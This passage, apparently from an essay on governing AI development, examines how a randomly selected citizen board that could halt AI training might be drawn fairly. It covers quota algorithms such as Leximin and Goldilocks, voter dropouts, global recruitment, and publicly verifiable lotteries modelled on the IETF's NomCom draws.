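A selfish leader in Zurich could gain $18. The $1 million job that a laboratory promised each member in an earlier example is worth more than 50,000 times as much. Higher stakes would presumably tempt more people, but members of a real board would also have reputations to protect and could go to prison, so it is hard to guess how far their behavior would differ from the experiment's results. The comparison between selection methods could also change, because a reminder that they were lucky may stop people from taking $18 from a stranger but not from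 accepting a $1 million job.

Berger and colleagues cite evidence that chief executives are more narcissistic than students, and suggest that a lottery might therefore reduce hubris even more among real leaders. But in their results, a lottery had the opposite effect on leaders who weren't overconfident, so the effect would depend on who was in the pool. The Zurich participants had volunteered for paid experiments, so they weren't a random sample even of students.

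The results of small experiments like these often fail to replicate. Drazen and colleagues note that one large project reproduced 11 of 18 findings in economics, while another reproduced only 35 of 97 in psychology. The psychology findings included more effects that appear only in certain subgroups, and such effects were less likely to be reproduced. Berger and colleagues' result for overconfident leaders is also a subgroup effect.

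A more relevant experiment would give panels of 15 a decision that matters to a company, and let the company supply most of the information and offer members a later reward. Some panels would be chosen by compulsory draw and others made up of volunteers. If 30% of the volunteer panels and 10% of the drawn panels sided with the company, researchers would need about 62 panels of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Paying all 1,860 people the $30 that participants earned in Zurich would cost about $56,000, not counting the company's rewards.

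## How a panel is drawn from a pool of people

Most citizens' assemblies fall between the compulsory and volunteer panels in that proposed experiment, because organisers invite people at random but can seat only those who accept.

### Random letters, then volunteers

In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia set up a citizens' assembly to consider a new voting system. The organisers sent letters to 23,034 randomly chosen people, and 1,715 of them, or 7.4%, were willing to serve. From these, the organisers randomly drew one man and one woman for each of 79 electoral districts. No Indigenous people were drawn, so the organisers added two, which brought the panel to 160 members.

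Both draws were random, but people chose whether to enter the second one. The panel was therefore drawn by lot from volunteers, as in Athens, except that only people who had received a letter could volunteer.

The letters make it harder for an interest group to fill the pool. Suppose 1% of people have ties to one AI company and all of them accept, while everyone else accepts at British Columbia's rate. People with ties then make up 12% of the pool, compared with 40% in the earlier example of open applications. The example board would have about a 0.01% chance of a majority with ties.

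Drawing a panel from a pool works only if the recruiters follow the rules. A recruiter for the Irish Citizens' Assembly in 2017 and 2018 found seven participants through his own contacts (Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia, *Mini-Public Selection*, 2023). Opponents of the assembly's recommendations then questioned whether the whole panel was biased.

### Quotas and unequal chances

Some groups, such as college graduates, tend to accept invitations more often than others, so a simple random draw from the pool would seat too many of them. Organisers therefore set quotas, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40, and choose at random among the panels that satisfy every quota.

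Quotas make it impossible to give every volunteer the same chance of selection when some groups volunteer less than others. Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia imagine a climate panel of 100 people drawn from 1,000 volunteers. In the population, 18% of people are "not very concerned" about climate change, but only 5% of the volunteers are. If the panel is to have 18 members from this group, its 50 volunteers must have a 36% chance on average, while the other 950 have about 9%.

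With several overlapping quotas, even finding one valid panel is a hard computing problem. Older methods added people one at a time and avoided anyone who seemed likely to cause a quota violation later. They usually found a panel, but nobody controlled the chances that individual volunteers ended up with. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, developed a method called Leximin, which makes the lowest chance as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. It works roughly like this:

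1. The computer finds a few panels that meet the quotas.
2. It works out which lottery over those panels treats the worst-off volunteers best.
3. It looks for another valid panel that would improve the lottery, and adds it to the list.
4. When no further panel would help, it draws one panel from the list, using the probabilities it has worked out.

An invented example with six volunteers shows how a rare trait raises someone's chance of being chosen. The panel has two seats, and the quotas require one man and one woman, one younger and one older. The volunteers are an older woman, a younger woman, an older man and three younger men. The only valid panels pair the older woman with any of the three younger men, or the younger woman with the older man. Leximin gives each of these four panels a 25% chance. The older woman is on three of them, so her chance is 75%, while everyone else has 25%.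 Without quotas, each volunteer would have a 33% chance.

Flanigan and colleagues compared Leximin with an older method on data from ten real assemblies. These are four of them:

| Organiser | Volunteers | Seats | Average chance | Lowest chance, older method | Lowest chance, Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition Foundation (UK) | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | At most 0.03% | 2.6% |
| Sortition Foundation (UK) | 161 | 44 | 27.3% | At most 0.15% | 8.6% |
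| Nexus (Germany) | 342 | 170 | 49.7% | At most 2.24% | 32.5% |
| MASS LBP (Canada) | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | At most 14.9% | 20.0% |

The older method had in practice excluded some volunteers from nearly all of these assemblies. The Canadian assembly was an exception because its quotas were mild. Across the ten assemblies, between 13% and 56% of volunteers were less likely to be chosen under the older method than anyone was under Leximin. By June 2021, the Sortition Foundation had used Leximin to select more than 40 panels.

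The mathematical result is that, for a given pool and set of quotas, no other method can give a better chance to the volunteer least likely to be chosen. But this applies only to people in the pool, which in British Columbia left out the more than 90% of invitees who declined or never replied. Quotas also correct imbalances only in the traits that organisers measure. If people who distrust technology companies ignore official letters, a panel with the right mix of ages and regions will still contain too few of them.

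### Lying to get a seat

Volunteers usually report their own traits, some of which nobody can check, such as an opinion about climate change. A volunteer can therefore improve their chance of being chosen by falsely claiming a rare trait.

In the example with six volunteers, suppose the younger woman says she is older. Every panel that appears valid now pairs one of the two "older" women with one of the three younger men. Under Leximin, her chance rises from 25% to 50%. The older man's chance falls to zero, because the pool no longer seems to contain a younger woman to sit with him. Half the time, the organisers would unknowingly seat two younger people.

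Leximin is vulnerable to lying because it raises low chances of selection without limiting high ones. In theory, a volunteer who guesses which trait the organisers most need and falsely claims it can become almost certain of a seat, even in a large pool. An alternative called Minimax makes the highest chance as low as possible. It resists lying very well, but often leaves many volunteers with no chance of a seat.

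Carmel Baharav and Bailey Flanigan looked for a compromise in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*. Their method, Goldilocks, chooses the lottery that makes this sum as small as possible:

(highest chance / average chance) + (average chance / lowest chance)

The first term grows when somebody's chance is too high, and the second when somebody's is too low. Organisers can give the second term more weight if they care more about fairness than about lying. With equal weights, the six volunteers have these chances:

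| Volunteer | Leximin | Goldilocks | Minimax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older woman | 75% | 58% | 50% |
| Younger woman | 25% | 42% | 50% |
| Older man | 25% | 42% | 50% |
| Three younger men | 25% each | 19% each | 50% between them |
| Younger woman, if she lies about her age | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Lying raises her chance of selection by 25 percentage points under Leximin, by 8 under Goldilocks and not at all under Minimax. (The Goldilocks figure leaves the older man out of the sum after the lie, since no panel could then include him.) But Minimax allows any split of the three younger men's 50%, so one of them could get all of it and the other two nothing. Goldilocks gives each of them some chance, though a smaller one than Leximin does.

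Baharav and Flanigan also prove a limit for larger pools. If c people out of n volunteers lie together, the most that any of them can gain under Goldilocks is roughly proportional to √c / n. Doubling the pool, which organisers can do by sending more letters, therefore halves the limit. The limit holds even if the liars know exactly who else is in the pool, which most real liars would not. But this simple form of it requires many volunteers with each combination of traits that occurs in the pool. That is unlikely when organisers set many quotas, because few volunteers will then share the same combination.

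On data from real assemblies, Goldilocks kept both the lowest and the highest chance of selection in the pool close to their best possible values. But the best possible highest chance is sometimes still 100%. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) compares four methods, including Goldilocks, on 47 real draws, and the median highest chance was 100% under each method. This means that in at least half of the draws, somebody was certain or nearly certain of a seat. If every valid panel needs the same person, better software can't fix this, and the organisers would have to loosen the quotas or recruit more people like that person.

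### Fair chances and organised factions

Leximin and Goldilocks equalise individuals' chances of selection, but this does not necessarily stop a group from being drawn together. Suppose 30 people volunteer for the example board and the organisers toss a coin to choose between two panels of 15 with no members in common. Everyone has a 50% chance of a seat, so the draw is fair to individuals. But if eight allies are all on the same panel, they have a 50% chance of controlling the board. In a plain draw of 15 from the 30, the chance that all eight get seats is about 0.1%.

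Real draws are less extreme, but Leximin and Goldilocks still draw from a fairly short list of panels, and de Azevedo and Gölz warn that this can strongly link some volunteers' chances of selection. Many lists can also produce the same individual chances, so details of the software determine which one is used. Someone who controlled those details could put allies on the same panels without changing anyone's chance of selection.

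*Maximally Random Sortition* proposes choosing with equal probability among all the panels that meet the quotas. The software does this by counting the valid panels and using the counts to draw one. The result is the same as if organisers drew 15 names at random repeatedly until a draw met every quota, which would take far too long. Organisers cannot choose the list, and the outcome is as hard to predict as the quotas allow, which makes it harder to bribe future members.

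De Azevedo and Gölz tried the method on 86 real draws, mainly from Britain, Canada and Australia. It produced a panel in 78 of them within 20 minutes. The eight draws in which it failed all had quotas on at least eight traits.

They also tested whether panels would match the population on a trait the organisers had forgotten. For each draw, they removed one quota, such as the one on age, and checked how often the panel would have met it anyway. The standard versions of Leximin and Goldilocks had no chance of meeting many of the removed quotas, because none of the panels on their short lists did. The maximally random method did better, and its panels contained more distinct combinations of traits.

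But it treats individuals less equally. Across the 47 draws, the lowest chance any individual had of being selected averaged 3.4%, compared with 8.0% under Leximin. A combined version is designed to give individuals the same chances as Leximin while spreading the draw over as many panels as possible. It kept nearly all of the extra diversity, but finished in time on only 48 of the 86 draws.

An AI board probably needs the combined version more than a climate assembly does, because organised factions have more to gain from the board. If the computation takes too long, the organisers could drop one or two quotas. The method doesn't remove the incentive to lie. De Azevedo and Gölz prove that, under certain assumptions, its resistance to lying is the best possible as pools grow, but in the example with six volunteers the younger woman gains as much from lying as under Leximin.

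### Members who drop out

Months can pass between the draw and the first meeting, and some members never turn up. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, examined dropouts from 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people without permanent housing and those with the least education dropped out more often. A panel that matched the population when it was drawn could therefore be wealthier and older by the time it met.

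Organisers usually keep alternates ready, and some select an entire second panel and pay its members to attend the first day. Assos and colleagues instead estimate how likely each member is to leave, simulate 300 possible sets of dropouts, and pick the alternates who would best restore the quotas on average. In simulations that used the true dropout rates, having half as many alternates as panel members worked as well as waiting to see who left and choosing replacements from the whole pool.

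The method did less well when tested on actual dropouts from three American assemblies. Using estimated dropout rates worked best in only one of them. In the other two, assuming that everyone was equally likely to leave worked better, although only one person dropped out of one of these. The rates for each assembly were estimated using data from only the other two, so this is a weak test of what organisers could do with better records.

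The computer picks the alternates without any randomness, which is a more serious problem for an AI body. Somebody who learned which traits the alternates needed to have could claim them and get a seat without winning a lottery. Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025), in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, confirm that this kind of selection often makes particular people certain to be chosen. They propose drawing a panel that can lose members and still roughly meet its quotas, while keeping everyone's chance of selection between a minimum and a maximum set by the organisers. Narrowing this range makes the final panel less representative, at a roughly steady rate.

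Gambhir and colleagues also drop the assumption that people leave independently. Bad weather or a lost email can remove several members at once, so their method prepares for the most damaging pattern of departures, within limits. On real data, preparing for too much damage tended to give worse results than preparing for too little. An AI company could deliberately cause such a pattern by offering jobs to the members most likely to order a halt. But Gambhir and colleagues measure only whether the remaining panel matches its quotas, which it could still do after losing everyone who would have voted against the company.

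If each member of the example board has a 10% chance of leaving during the term, there is an 18% chance that at least three leave, which would make a halt much easier to block. The board therefore needs replacements quickly. Drawing each replacement at random when the seat becomes vacant would be safest. If an ordered list of alternates were already public, a company that liked the first one could pay a member to resign.

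### Choosing quotas for an AI board

A board of 15 has room for only a few quotas. Age, sex, region and education are sensible choices because they affect how people encounter AI and documents can confirm most of them. Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia warn that a panel on AI regulation whose members are chosen for technical knowledge might underrepresent older people and those with less education or less access to technology.

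Organisers may also want a quota on attitudes to AI, since people who are frightened or excited by it are probably more likely to volunteer. But volunteers can easily lie about their attitudes. In the climate example, a volunteer who falsely claimed to be unconcerned would roughly quadruple their chance of being selected. The organisers could ask about AI among a dozen other subjects before revealing what the panel is for, so that volunteers wouldn't know which answer would help them get selected. Some people would then withdraw when they learned the subject, so the organisers would need more alternates.

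A quota for technical experts could give a company seats directly. Suppose at least two of the 15 members must have trained large AI models, and only four of the 500 volunteers have done so. Each of those four then has a 50% chance of being chosen, on average, while each of the others has under 3%. If all four work for the same company, it is certain to get both reserved seats. Panels can avoid this by hearing experts as witnesses instead of reserving seats for them.

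If the rules set an upper limit of, say, two members with ties to AI companies, those companies can't get a majority through such members, however many of them volunteer. A lottery alone only makes such a majority unlikely. But the limit is certain to work only if the organisers can find the ties. They can check payrolls and share registers, but they can't check for a private promise of a job.

A board that can halt training could reasonably exclude current employees and contractors of AI laboratories, and anyone who directly owns shares in those laboratories. Former employees could hold at most one seat between them. Shares held through a pension or index fund are harder to handle, because excluding everyone who owns them would remove much of the middle-aged population and leave a younger, poorer pool. The rules could allow these holdings up to a fixed value and let members sell any excess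 before taking their seats.

### A pool for the whole world

Random invitations need a list of people or addresses, and no such list covers the world. Britain has no population register, but organisers there can write to random addresses. In Germany, municipalities keep the registers, so organisers must first choose which municipalities to ask. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) studies how to choose them, and notes that the standard solution from survey research doesn't work for assemblies. German organisers divide the task into 42 separate draws, one for each combination of state and municipality size.

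For a global draw, organisers could pick random points on a population map, with crowded areas more likely to come up, and pay a local group to recruit people near each point. The weak point is the local recruiter, who might do what the Irish employee did, but in a place where no journalist would notice. Organisers could have two unconnected groups recruit at each point and draw from both lists, which would at least let them compare the lists.

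*Federated Assemblies* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) proposes building upwards from local assemblies. Towns would draw their own assemblies, a regional assembly would draw its members from those, and so on up to a global one. Seats would depend on population. In an invented example, two countries of 90 million and 10 million people each have an assembly of 100 and share a board of 10. The large country gets nine seats and the small one gets one. A resident of the large country is less likely to reach the national assembly but more likely to be drawn from it for the board, so everyone has the same 1 in 10 million chance of reaching the board.

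This approach could also help with fake identities, a serious problem for any global body that recruits online. Small communities would confirm that their members exist and join only with communities they trusted to do the same. Halpern and colleagues prove that the approach produces the right chances of selection and numbers of seats for assemblies arranged in a simple hierarchy, such as towns within regions. They say they don't know who would set the system up or pay for it.

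The rule guarantees each country its population share of the seats, rounded down. On an example global board of 15, only India and China have enough people to be sure of a seat. Each would get two or three, so a government that rigged its own national draw would still be far from a majority. The United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, would have about a 60% chance of getting one seat and would otherwise get none. Its government would therefore have little reason to let the board halt an American training run.

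## How the public can check that a draw was honest

All of these methods assume that the organisers accept the first panel they draw. Suppose a company has captured 30% of the pool, which gives it a 5% chance of a majority on the example board in an honest draw. If an organiser secretly draws ten times and keeps the panel that most favours the company, its chance of a majority rises to 40% (1 − 0.95^10). With 45 secret draws, it rises to 90%.

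Computers make this kind of cheating very easy. If the company had captured only 10% of the pool, an honest draw would give it a majority about 3 times in 100,000. But a computer can make 100,000 draws in seconds, and the organiser would have more than a 95% chance of finding at least one that gave the company a majority. A lottery therefore protects a board only if nobody can repeat the draw in private.

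### A rigged lottery and a badly mixed one

Eddie Tipton headed information security at the Multi-State Lottery Association, which runs games for many US states, and he wrote software that picked winning numbers. He added code that made the numbers predictable on a few days each year. The software worked properly on all other days, so testing its output was unlikely to reveal the fraud. Tipton, his brother and a friend won prizes in several states. Investigators caught him after people recognised him in a security video, buying a ticket worth $16.5 million, and he pleaded guilty in 2017. Nobody had found the fraud by checking a draw, because outsiders had no way to repeat one.

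A draw can also go wrong when nobody cheats. In December 1969, US officials drew capsules containing birth dates from a jar on live television to decide the order in which the army would call up young men for the Vietnam War. They had loaded the capsules month by month and mixed them badly. January dates averaged about 201st in the order and December dates about 122nd. A fair draw would give every month an average near 183.5. Although viewers could see that nobody was picking dates on purpose, they couldn't tell that men born in December were more likely to go to war.

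### Settling everything before the random number exists

The remedy is to make every choice before anyone can know what it will lead to:

1. The organisers publish the pool as a numbered list and give people time to dispute it.
2. They publish the exact calculation that will turn a random number into a panel.
3. They name a public source that will produce the random number on a later date, such as a national lottery.
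4. Everyone waits for that date.
5. The organisers put the number into the calculation and announce the panel.
6. Anyone who likes can repeat the calculation and object if the answer is different.

The organiser should number the list and choose the source of the random number before that number is drawn. If he saw the number first, he could put his allies in the winning positions. If he chose the source afterwards, he could try the lotteries of ten countries and use the one that gave the panel he liked best.

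*Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004) contains the best-known instructions for a draw of this kind. People usually call it RFC 3797, after its number in the series where the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes its standards and procedures.

#### A draw from seven people

The method relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a number of fixed length. The same text always gives the same number, but changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to aim for a particular result except by trying one text after another.

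Suppose the organisers want three people from a pool of seven: 1 Ana, 2 Ben, 3 Chloe, 4 Dev, 5 Ella, 6 Femi and 7 Grace. They write the winning lottery numbers as a line of text, sorting each lottery's numbers from smallest to largest so that everyone writes the same line. They add a counter to both ends of the line and hash it once for each pick, raising the counter each time. Real hashes are enormous numbers, but suppose the first three are 30, 46 and 83. The organisers divide each hash by the number of people still on the list and add one to the remainder to get the position of the person picked.

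| Pick | Hash | People left | Remainder | Position | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 7 | 2 | 3 | Chloe |
| 2 | 46 | 6 | 4 | 5 | Femi |
| 3 | 83 | 5 | 3 | 4 | Ella |

Now suppose somebody points out that Ben was never eligible, so the organisers delete him and run the same calculation again. The new panel is Ana, Dev and Grace. Ben wasn't on the first panel, but removing him replaced every member.

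This gives an organiser a way to cheat without touching the random number. If four names on the list are doubtful and he can decide whether to keep each one after the lottery, he can choose from 16 lists. A faction with a 5% chance in an honest draw then has a 56% chance (1 − 0.95^16). Eastlake therefore insists that the numbering never change once the list is public. Doubtful names stay on it, and if the draw picks someone who turns out to be ineligible, the organisers go on to the next pick. A decision about one doubtful name can then affect only one seat.

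#### How much randomness a draw needs

The source of randomness must also have enough possible results. If it were a single three-digit number, a dishonest organiser could test a million orderings of the list in advance and publish the one in which the most numbers produced the outcome he wanted. That would raise a 5% chance of that outcome to between 8% and 9%. With billions of possible results, the same method would gain him almost nothing. A fixed rule for the order, such as alphabetical, also removes most of his choice.

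Eastlake calculates that a perfectly random choice of 10 people from 100 needs about 44 bits of randomness from the sources, the equivalent of 44 coin tosses. Drawing the example board from a pool of 10,000 would take about 159 bits. Eastlake (2024), in *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection*, a proposed replacement that has since expired, estimates that a US Powerball draw supplies about 30 bits. Even five such lotteries would therefore fall slightly short. This hardly matters, because the only effect is that some possible panels can't come up, and nobody could use that to help a faction.

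Using too many sources also causes problems, since any of them might be late or cancelled, and somebody would then have to decide what to do. Eastlake recommends three or four, and warns against using share prices and trading volumes because companies merge, split their shares or stop trading.

### The committee that picks the internet's leaders

The IETF writes many of the technical standards that let computers communicate over the internet. Each year its nominating committee, or NomCom, chooses people for leadership posts. The IETF's *NomCom 2026–2027* (2026) lists 14 posts to fill in the current round. The committee's chair draws its ten voting members by lot from volunteers. For the first three years a member of the clergy pulled names out of a container, and in the fourth year the chair's spouse did it. The IETF has used an algorithm to draw the names since 1997.

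Kucherawy, Hinden and Livingood set out the current rules in *IAB, IESG, IETF Trust, and IETF LLC Selection, Confirmation, and Recall Process*:

- Volunteers have at least 30 days to come forward. People who already sit on the leadership bodies can't volunteer, and neither can the organisation's own staff.
- The chair should publish the pool and the method at least a week before the draw, and the method must use data that nobody can know until the day of the draw.
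- No more than two of the ten may have the same main employer. The chair skips anyone who would be the third.
- Anyone in the community then has at least a week to challenge the result, and the chair has 48 hours to offer a solution.
- Members can't be chosen for any post that their own committee fills.
- Other bodies must confirm the committee's choices. Some of these bodies consist of sitting leaders.

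Committee members can't choose themselves during their term, but next year's committee can pick a former member. In most organisations this would invite people to trade favours, but that is harder here because this year's members don't know who will be drawn next year.

The rules allow people to nominate themselves for a leadership post, but the committee should treat campaigning as unacceptable.

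#### The draw in July 2026

Mishra (2026), in *NomCom 2026-2027 Volunteer Selection Process*, named four lotteries as the sources of randomness: New Zealand's Lotto, the US Powerball, EuroMillions and a Western Australian game. The pool had 168 people. The first hash left a remainder of 20 when divided by 168, so the first seat went to the 21st person on the list (IETF, *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 10/10 Volunteers*, 2026). That announcement includes the lottery numbers, all the hashes and every position, so a reader with a little programming experience can repeat the whole draw in minutes.

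The limit on employers changed the result. Four of the first ten people drawn worked for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. The chair kept the first two and skipped the other two and a fifth Huawei employee drawn later, so it took 13 picks to fill the ten seats.

The paperwork was not as good as the mathematics. The chair announced that all ten members had confirmed on 15 July, only four days after the last lottery. The same message included an earlier email that said both that the period for challenges had ended and that it would end on 22 July. This seems to have harmed nobody, but someone who had found an error on the sixth day might not have known whether they could still object.

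Only people who can write or run a program can check a draw themselves. In 2023 Paul Hoffman proposed a simpler method on an IETF mailing list after a colleague had trouble implementing RFC 3797. If internet engineers find the instructions awkward, the public will need help. For an AI board, a few universities and newspapers could each write their own checking software before the draw and publish the results afterward.

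### Arguments about drawing again

The IETF's worst argument over a draw came in 2006. The chair, Andrew Lange, had published the list of volunteers late, and it included an ineligible person, a sitting member of the Internet Architecture Board, one of the leadership bodies. The draw hadn't picked this person, but Lange cancelled the result, removed the name and drew again with new numbers. Before doing so, he consulted members of the bodies that the committee would help to fill.

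Phillip Hallam-Baker, an engineer, objected that the leadership could use this precedent to get rid of committee members it didn't want. He already thought the process was "a charade that was intended to concentrate power in the hands of the establishment", and that its only real defence was that administrators couldn't control the outcome. Michael StJohns, a former chair of the committee, agreed that no harm had been done and that the first result should stand. Carpenter (2006) replied to both on the IETF's discussion list that drawing again was the only way to be sure the selection was unbiased.

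They were arguing about two different mistakes, an ineligible name on the list and the list's late publication. The ineligible name was no reason to draw again, since Eastlake had explained two years earlier how to deal with one. The late list was more serious. A contributor to the Interesting People mailing list pointed out that the random numbers came out before anyone could challenge the names. According to the blog post *ietf nomcon fiasco* (2006), whoever compiled the list could therefore have biased the draw, but a second draw created another way to bias it.

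There is no evidence that Lange favoured anyone, and he apologised to the volunteers who had already learned that they were on the committee. But even one optional redraw nearly doubles a faction's chance, from 5% to 9.75%. A contributor to the IETF mailing list (2006) argued that the person running the draw should have no discretion and that the rules should specify what happens when something goes wrong. An AI board could do this by naming backup lotteries in advance and listing the only events that would trigger them, such as late publication of the list of people in the draw.

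The IETF has since become more careful about timing. In 2025 the chair first chose lotteries that would take place before the deadline for disputing the list. After people complained, he moved them all to later dates, as IETF's *NomCom 2025-2026 Volunteer Selection Process* (2025) explains. The 2026 schedule was slightly worse, because Powerball drew its numbers on the day the final list came out. The other three lotteries came later, so nobody could have predicted the panel.

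A rule about whom to skip can also cause trouble. In 2019 the chair had to revise the result after deciding that the employers of the current and past chairs shouldn't count towards the limit, according to IETF's *Updated Nomcom 2019-2020* (2019). The random numbers were sound, but the rule was vague enough to produce two different committees.

#### Replacing someone who says no

In 2015, one of the ten people drawn for the IETF's nominating committee couldn't serve. The chair used the same lottery numbers to find the 11th person and offered them the seat (IETF, *Nomcom 2015*, 2015). The public can check this easily, but everyone also knows who is next in line. Eastlake points out that a person who declines in effect hands the seat to somebody they can identify.

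His 2024 draft suggests using a hash chain. Before the draw, the organiser picks a secret number and hashes it, then hashes the result, and so on, perhaps 20 times. The organiser publishes only the last hash. When someone declines, the organiser reveals the previous hash in the chain and mixes it with the lottery numbers to draw a replacement. Anyone can hash the revealed hash and check that the result matches the published one, so the organiser can't have invented it afterwards.

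This keeps the next name secret from everyone except the organiser, who knows the whole chain. Once the lottery numbers are published, he can work out who would replace a member and tell a friend whether to decline. Waiting a few days for another public lottery would be safer, and a board that sits for two years can normally wait that long.

### Stronger sources of randomness

Public lotteries are probably a good enough source of randomness for the IETF. Eastlake reasons that anyone who could rig a lottery would do it for the jackpot, not to choose a committee of engineers. This argument is weaker for a board that can halt training, because controlling the board might be worth far more than a jackpot.

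Mixing several lotteries helps because an attacker who rigs an early one gains nothing if a later one is honest. The last lottery therefore matters most. If someone can choose among just ten possible results for it after seeing all the others, he again has ten draws and a 40% chance. Cryptographers have developed several methods that don't require trusting a lottery company.

#### Commit and reveal

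Several organisations can produce the random number together. For example, a laboratory, a trade union, a university and a consumer group might each pick a long secret number and publish its hash, which commits them to the number without revealing it. Once all the hashes are public, they reveal their numbers, and the organisers hash these together to get the result. An organisation can't change its number because the new one wouldn't match its published hash. If even one of the four chose at random and kept its number secret until the reveal, nobody could have predicted the result.

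The weakness is that somebody has to reveal last. If the laboratory waits until the other three have revealed, it can work out which panel its own number would produce and, if it doesn't like that panel, claim to have lost the number. If the organisers go ahead without that number, the laboratory has chosen between two panels. Four organisations working together in a larger group could each reveal or stay silent, which gives them 16 possible results and the same 56% chance as the four doubtful names. The organisers could demand a deposit that anyone who stays silent would lose, but it would have to be worth more than control of the board.

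#### Beacons run by a group

A randomness beacon is a service that publishes a new random number at regular intervals. If one organisation runs it, the public has to trust that organisation not to look ahead or pick the numbers. The beacon drand mostly solves this problem by dividing a secret key among many independent operators. In each round, the operators use their shares of the key to sign the round number, and any group above a set size can combine its partial signatures into a complete one. The complete signature is the same whichever operators take part, and its hash is the random number. Anyone can check the signature against the group's public key.

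This solves the problem of the last revealer, because an operator who stays silent changes nothing as long as enough of the others respond. With 20 operators and a threshold of 11, nine dishonest ones could neither predict a number nor block it. Ten couldn't predict it alone, but they could wait for one honest operator's partial signature and work out the number before anyone else. They could then withhold their own signatures, leaving the other ten operators one short. If the organisers responded by switching to another source, the dishonest operators would have gained a second draw. The organisers should therefore commit to waiting for the missing number, which stays the same however late it comes. Eleven dishonest operators still couldn't change the numbers, but they could calculate future ones and pass them to an organiser who hadn't yet fixed the list.

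#### Functions that take time

A verifiable delay function is a calculation that takes a long time to do but very little time to check. The usual version squares a huge number over and over, each time dividing the result by another huge number and keeping only the remainder. Each step starts from the result of the one before, so a thousand computers working together are no faster than one.

Suppose the organisers let the public send in numbers until noon, combine them all and run the result through a ten-hour delay function. Someone who sends in a number at 11:59 can't know what panel it will lead to, so he can't choose a number that helps him. The main danger is faster hardware. A machine ten times as fast would still need an hour, but one 1,000 times as fast would need only 36 seconds, so an attacker could use it to test a number before the deadline. In common versions, anyone who knows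 the factors of the huge number used for the division can also skip the wait, so the organisers have to create that number without anyone, including themselves, learning its factors.

#### Private tickets

These sources all lead to a public list of winners, whom a company can then approach. A verifiable random function lets people find out privately whether they have won. Each person in the pool combines a secret key with a public random number to get a ticket and a proof that the ticket is genuine. Only the holder can compute the ticket, but anyone can check the proof. The blockchain Algorand draws its short-lived groups this way, so outsiders don't learn who has won until the winners have acted.

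People in the pool have to register their keys before the public number comes out. Otherwise, someone could try many keys and register one that wins. If 15 of 10,000 people are to win, each key has about a 1 in 667 chance, so someone who tried 667 keys after the number came out would have about a 63% chance of finding a winner. The number of winners also varies if everyone with a low enough ticket wins. With 15 winners on average, there will be fewer than eight about 2% of the time, even if every winner comes forward.

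Private tickets suit a single secret vote much better than a board that has to meet and argue. They don't prevent bribery, because a winner who wants to sell a vote can show the buyer the proof.

For the example board, the organisers could sensibly combine lottery results from three countries with a drand number published an hour after the last lottery draw. Somebody would have to corrupt both the lotteries and drand to control the result. The organisers could use the same number to choose a stratified panel if they first published a numbered list of panels that met the quotas. Outsiders would also need a way to check how the organisers had produced that list.

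### What an honest draw leaves open

A correct calculation proves that the panel came from the published list, but not that the list was good. BTW Media's *the nomcom lottery and the insider pool* gives three ways to qualify for the IETF's draw: attending three of the last five meetings, in person or online; recently serving as chair or secretary of a working group; or writing at least two recent standards documents. *Nominating Committee Eligibility* (Duke, 2023) updated an older rule that required attendance in person. BTW Media argues that all three routes favour people whose employers give them time for the work, and that a fair draw reproduces that advantage. The criticism is reasonable, though a committee that judges engineers probably needs members who know them.

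An honest draw can still give one industry a majority, as the 2026 committee shows. It met the limit of two members per employer, but six of its ten members work for companies that make network equipment (Huawei, ZTE, Cisco, Ericsson and Nokia). These companies compete, and nothing suggests that their employees voted together. But on the example board, a limit of two members per company would let four AI laboratories hold eight seats, which is a majority, and all four might oppose a halt. Preventing this would require a limit on the total number of members with ties to the industry.

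Verification also ends when the members take their seats. Under the IETF's rules, a member who changes employer can stay on the committee, even if that gives one company three votes. A company that lost the draw could therefore exceed the limit by hiring sitting members. This may be harmless in a committee that serves for 15 months and then dissolves, but an AI board would need to remove anyone who took a job with a company it oversees. It would also need someone to keep checking members' jobs, payments and shares after they are seated, which is slower than checking a hash and more likely to lead to disputes.

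The officials who decide eligibility also keep their power, like the men who filled the bags of names in Florence. They could reject 500 critics of a laboratory before publishing the list, and every later step would still be correct.

### Public names and members' safety

The IETF can publish its whole pool because the volunteers already take part in its work under their own names. People conscripted for an AI board wouldn't have chosen to be in public view. If the organisers published 10,000 names, a company could research all of them before the draw, and people angry about AI could threaten whoever got a seat.

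Organisers can hide the names and still let the public check the draw. Before the draw, they give each person in the pool a long secret code and publish a numbered list of hashes, each made from one person's name and code. Everyone in the pool can check that their own entry is on the list. After the draw, the organisers reveal the name and code behind each winning entry, and anyone can hash them and compare the result with the published list to confirm that no winner was replaced.

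Outsiders couldn't see whether the other entries belonged to real people, so an auditor would need to check some of them in confidence. A cheat would need to fake about 30% of the entries to get a 5% chance of a majority, and an auditor who checked just 20 entries would then find at least one fake 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.7^20). Once the list is fixed, the public random number should decide which entries the auditor checks, or the organisers could steer the auditor towards the real ones. The audit wouldn't reveal eligible people whom the organisers had left out, so the organisers should also notify everyone they reject.

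The case for keeping members' names secret is weaker once they have power. Secrecy would keep journalists from looking into members' interests and former colleagues from reporting something the vetting missed. A company that learned the names from a leak could also approach the members before the public knew who they were. It seems better to publish the names of a standing board's members, pay for their security, and keep their addresses and families out of the public record.

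Members of a jury that decides one question in two weeks could stay anonymous until they had voted, while a judge or an auditor checked their interests. Publishing their names afterwards would let outsiders look for suspicious jobs and payments, but would also expose jurors to revenge from the losing side. Delaying publication by a year or two might reduce that risk without keeping bribes hidden permanently, though a company could wait longer before paying.

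## What randomly selected panels on AI have done in practice

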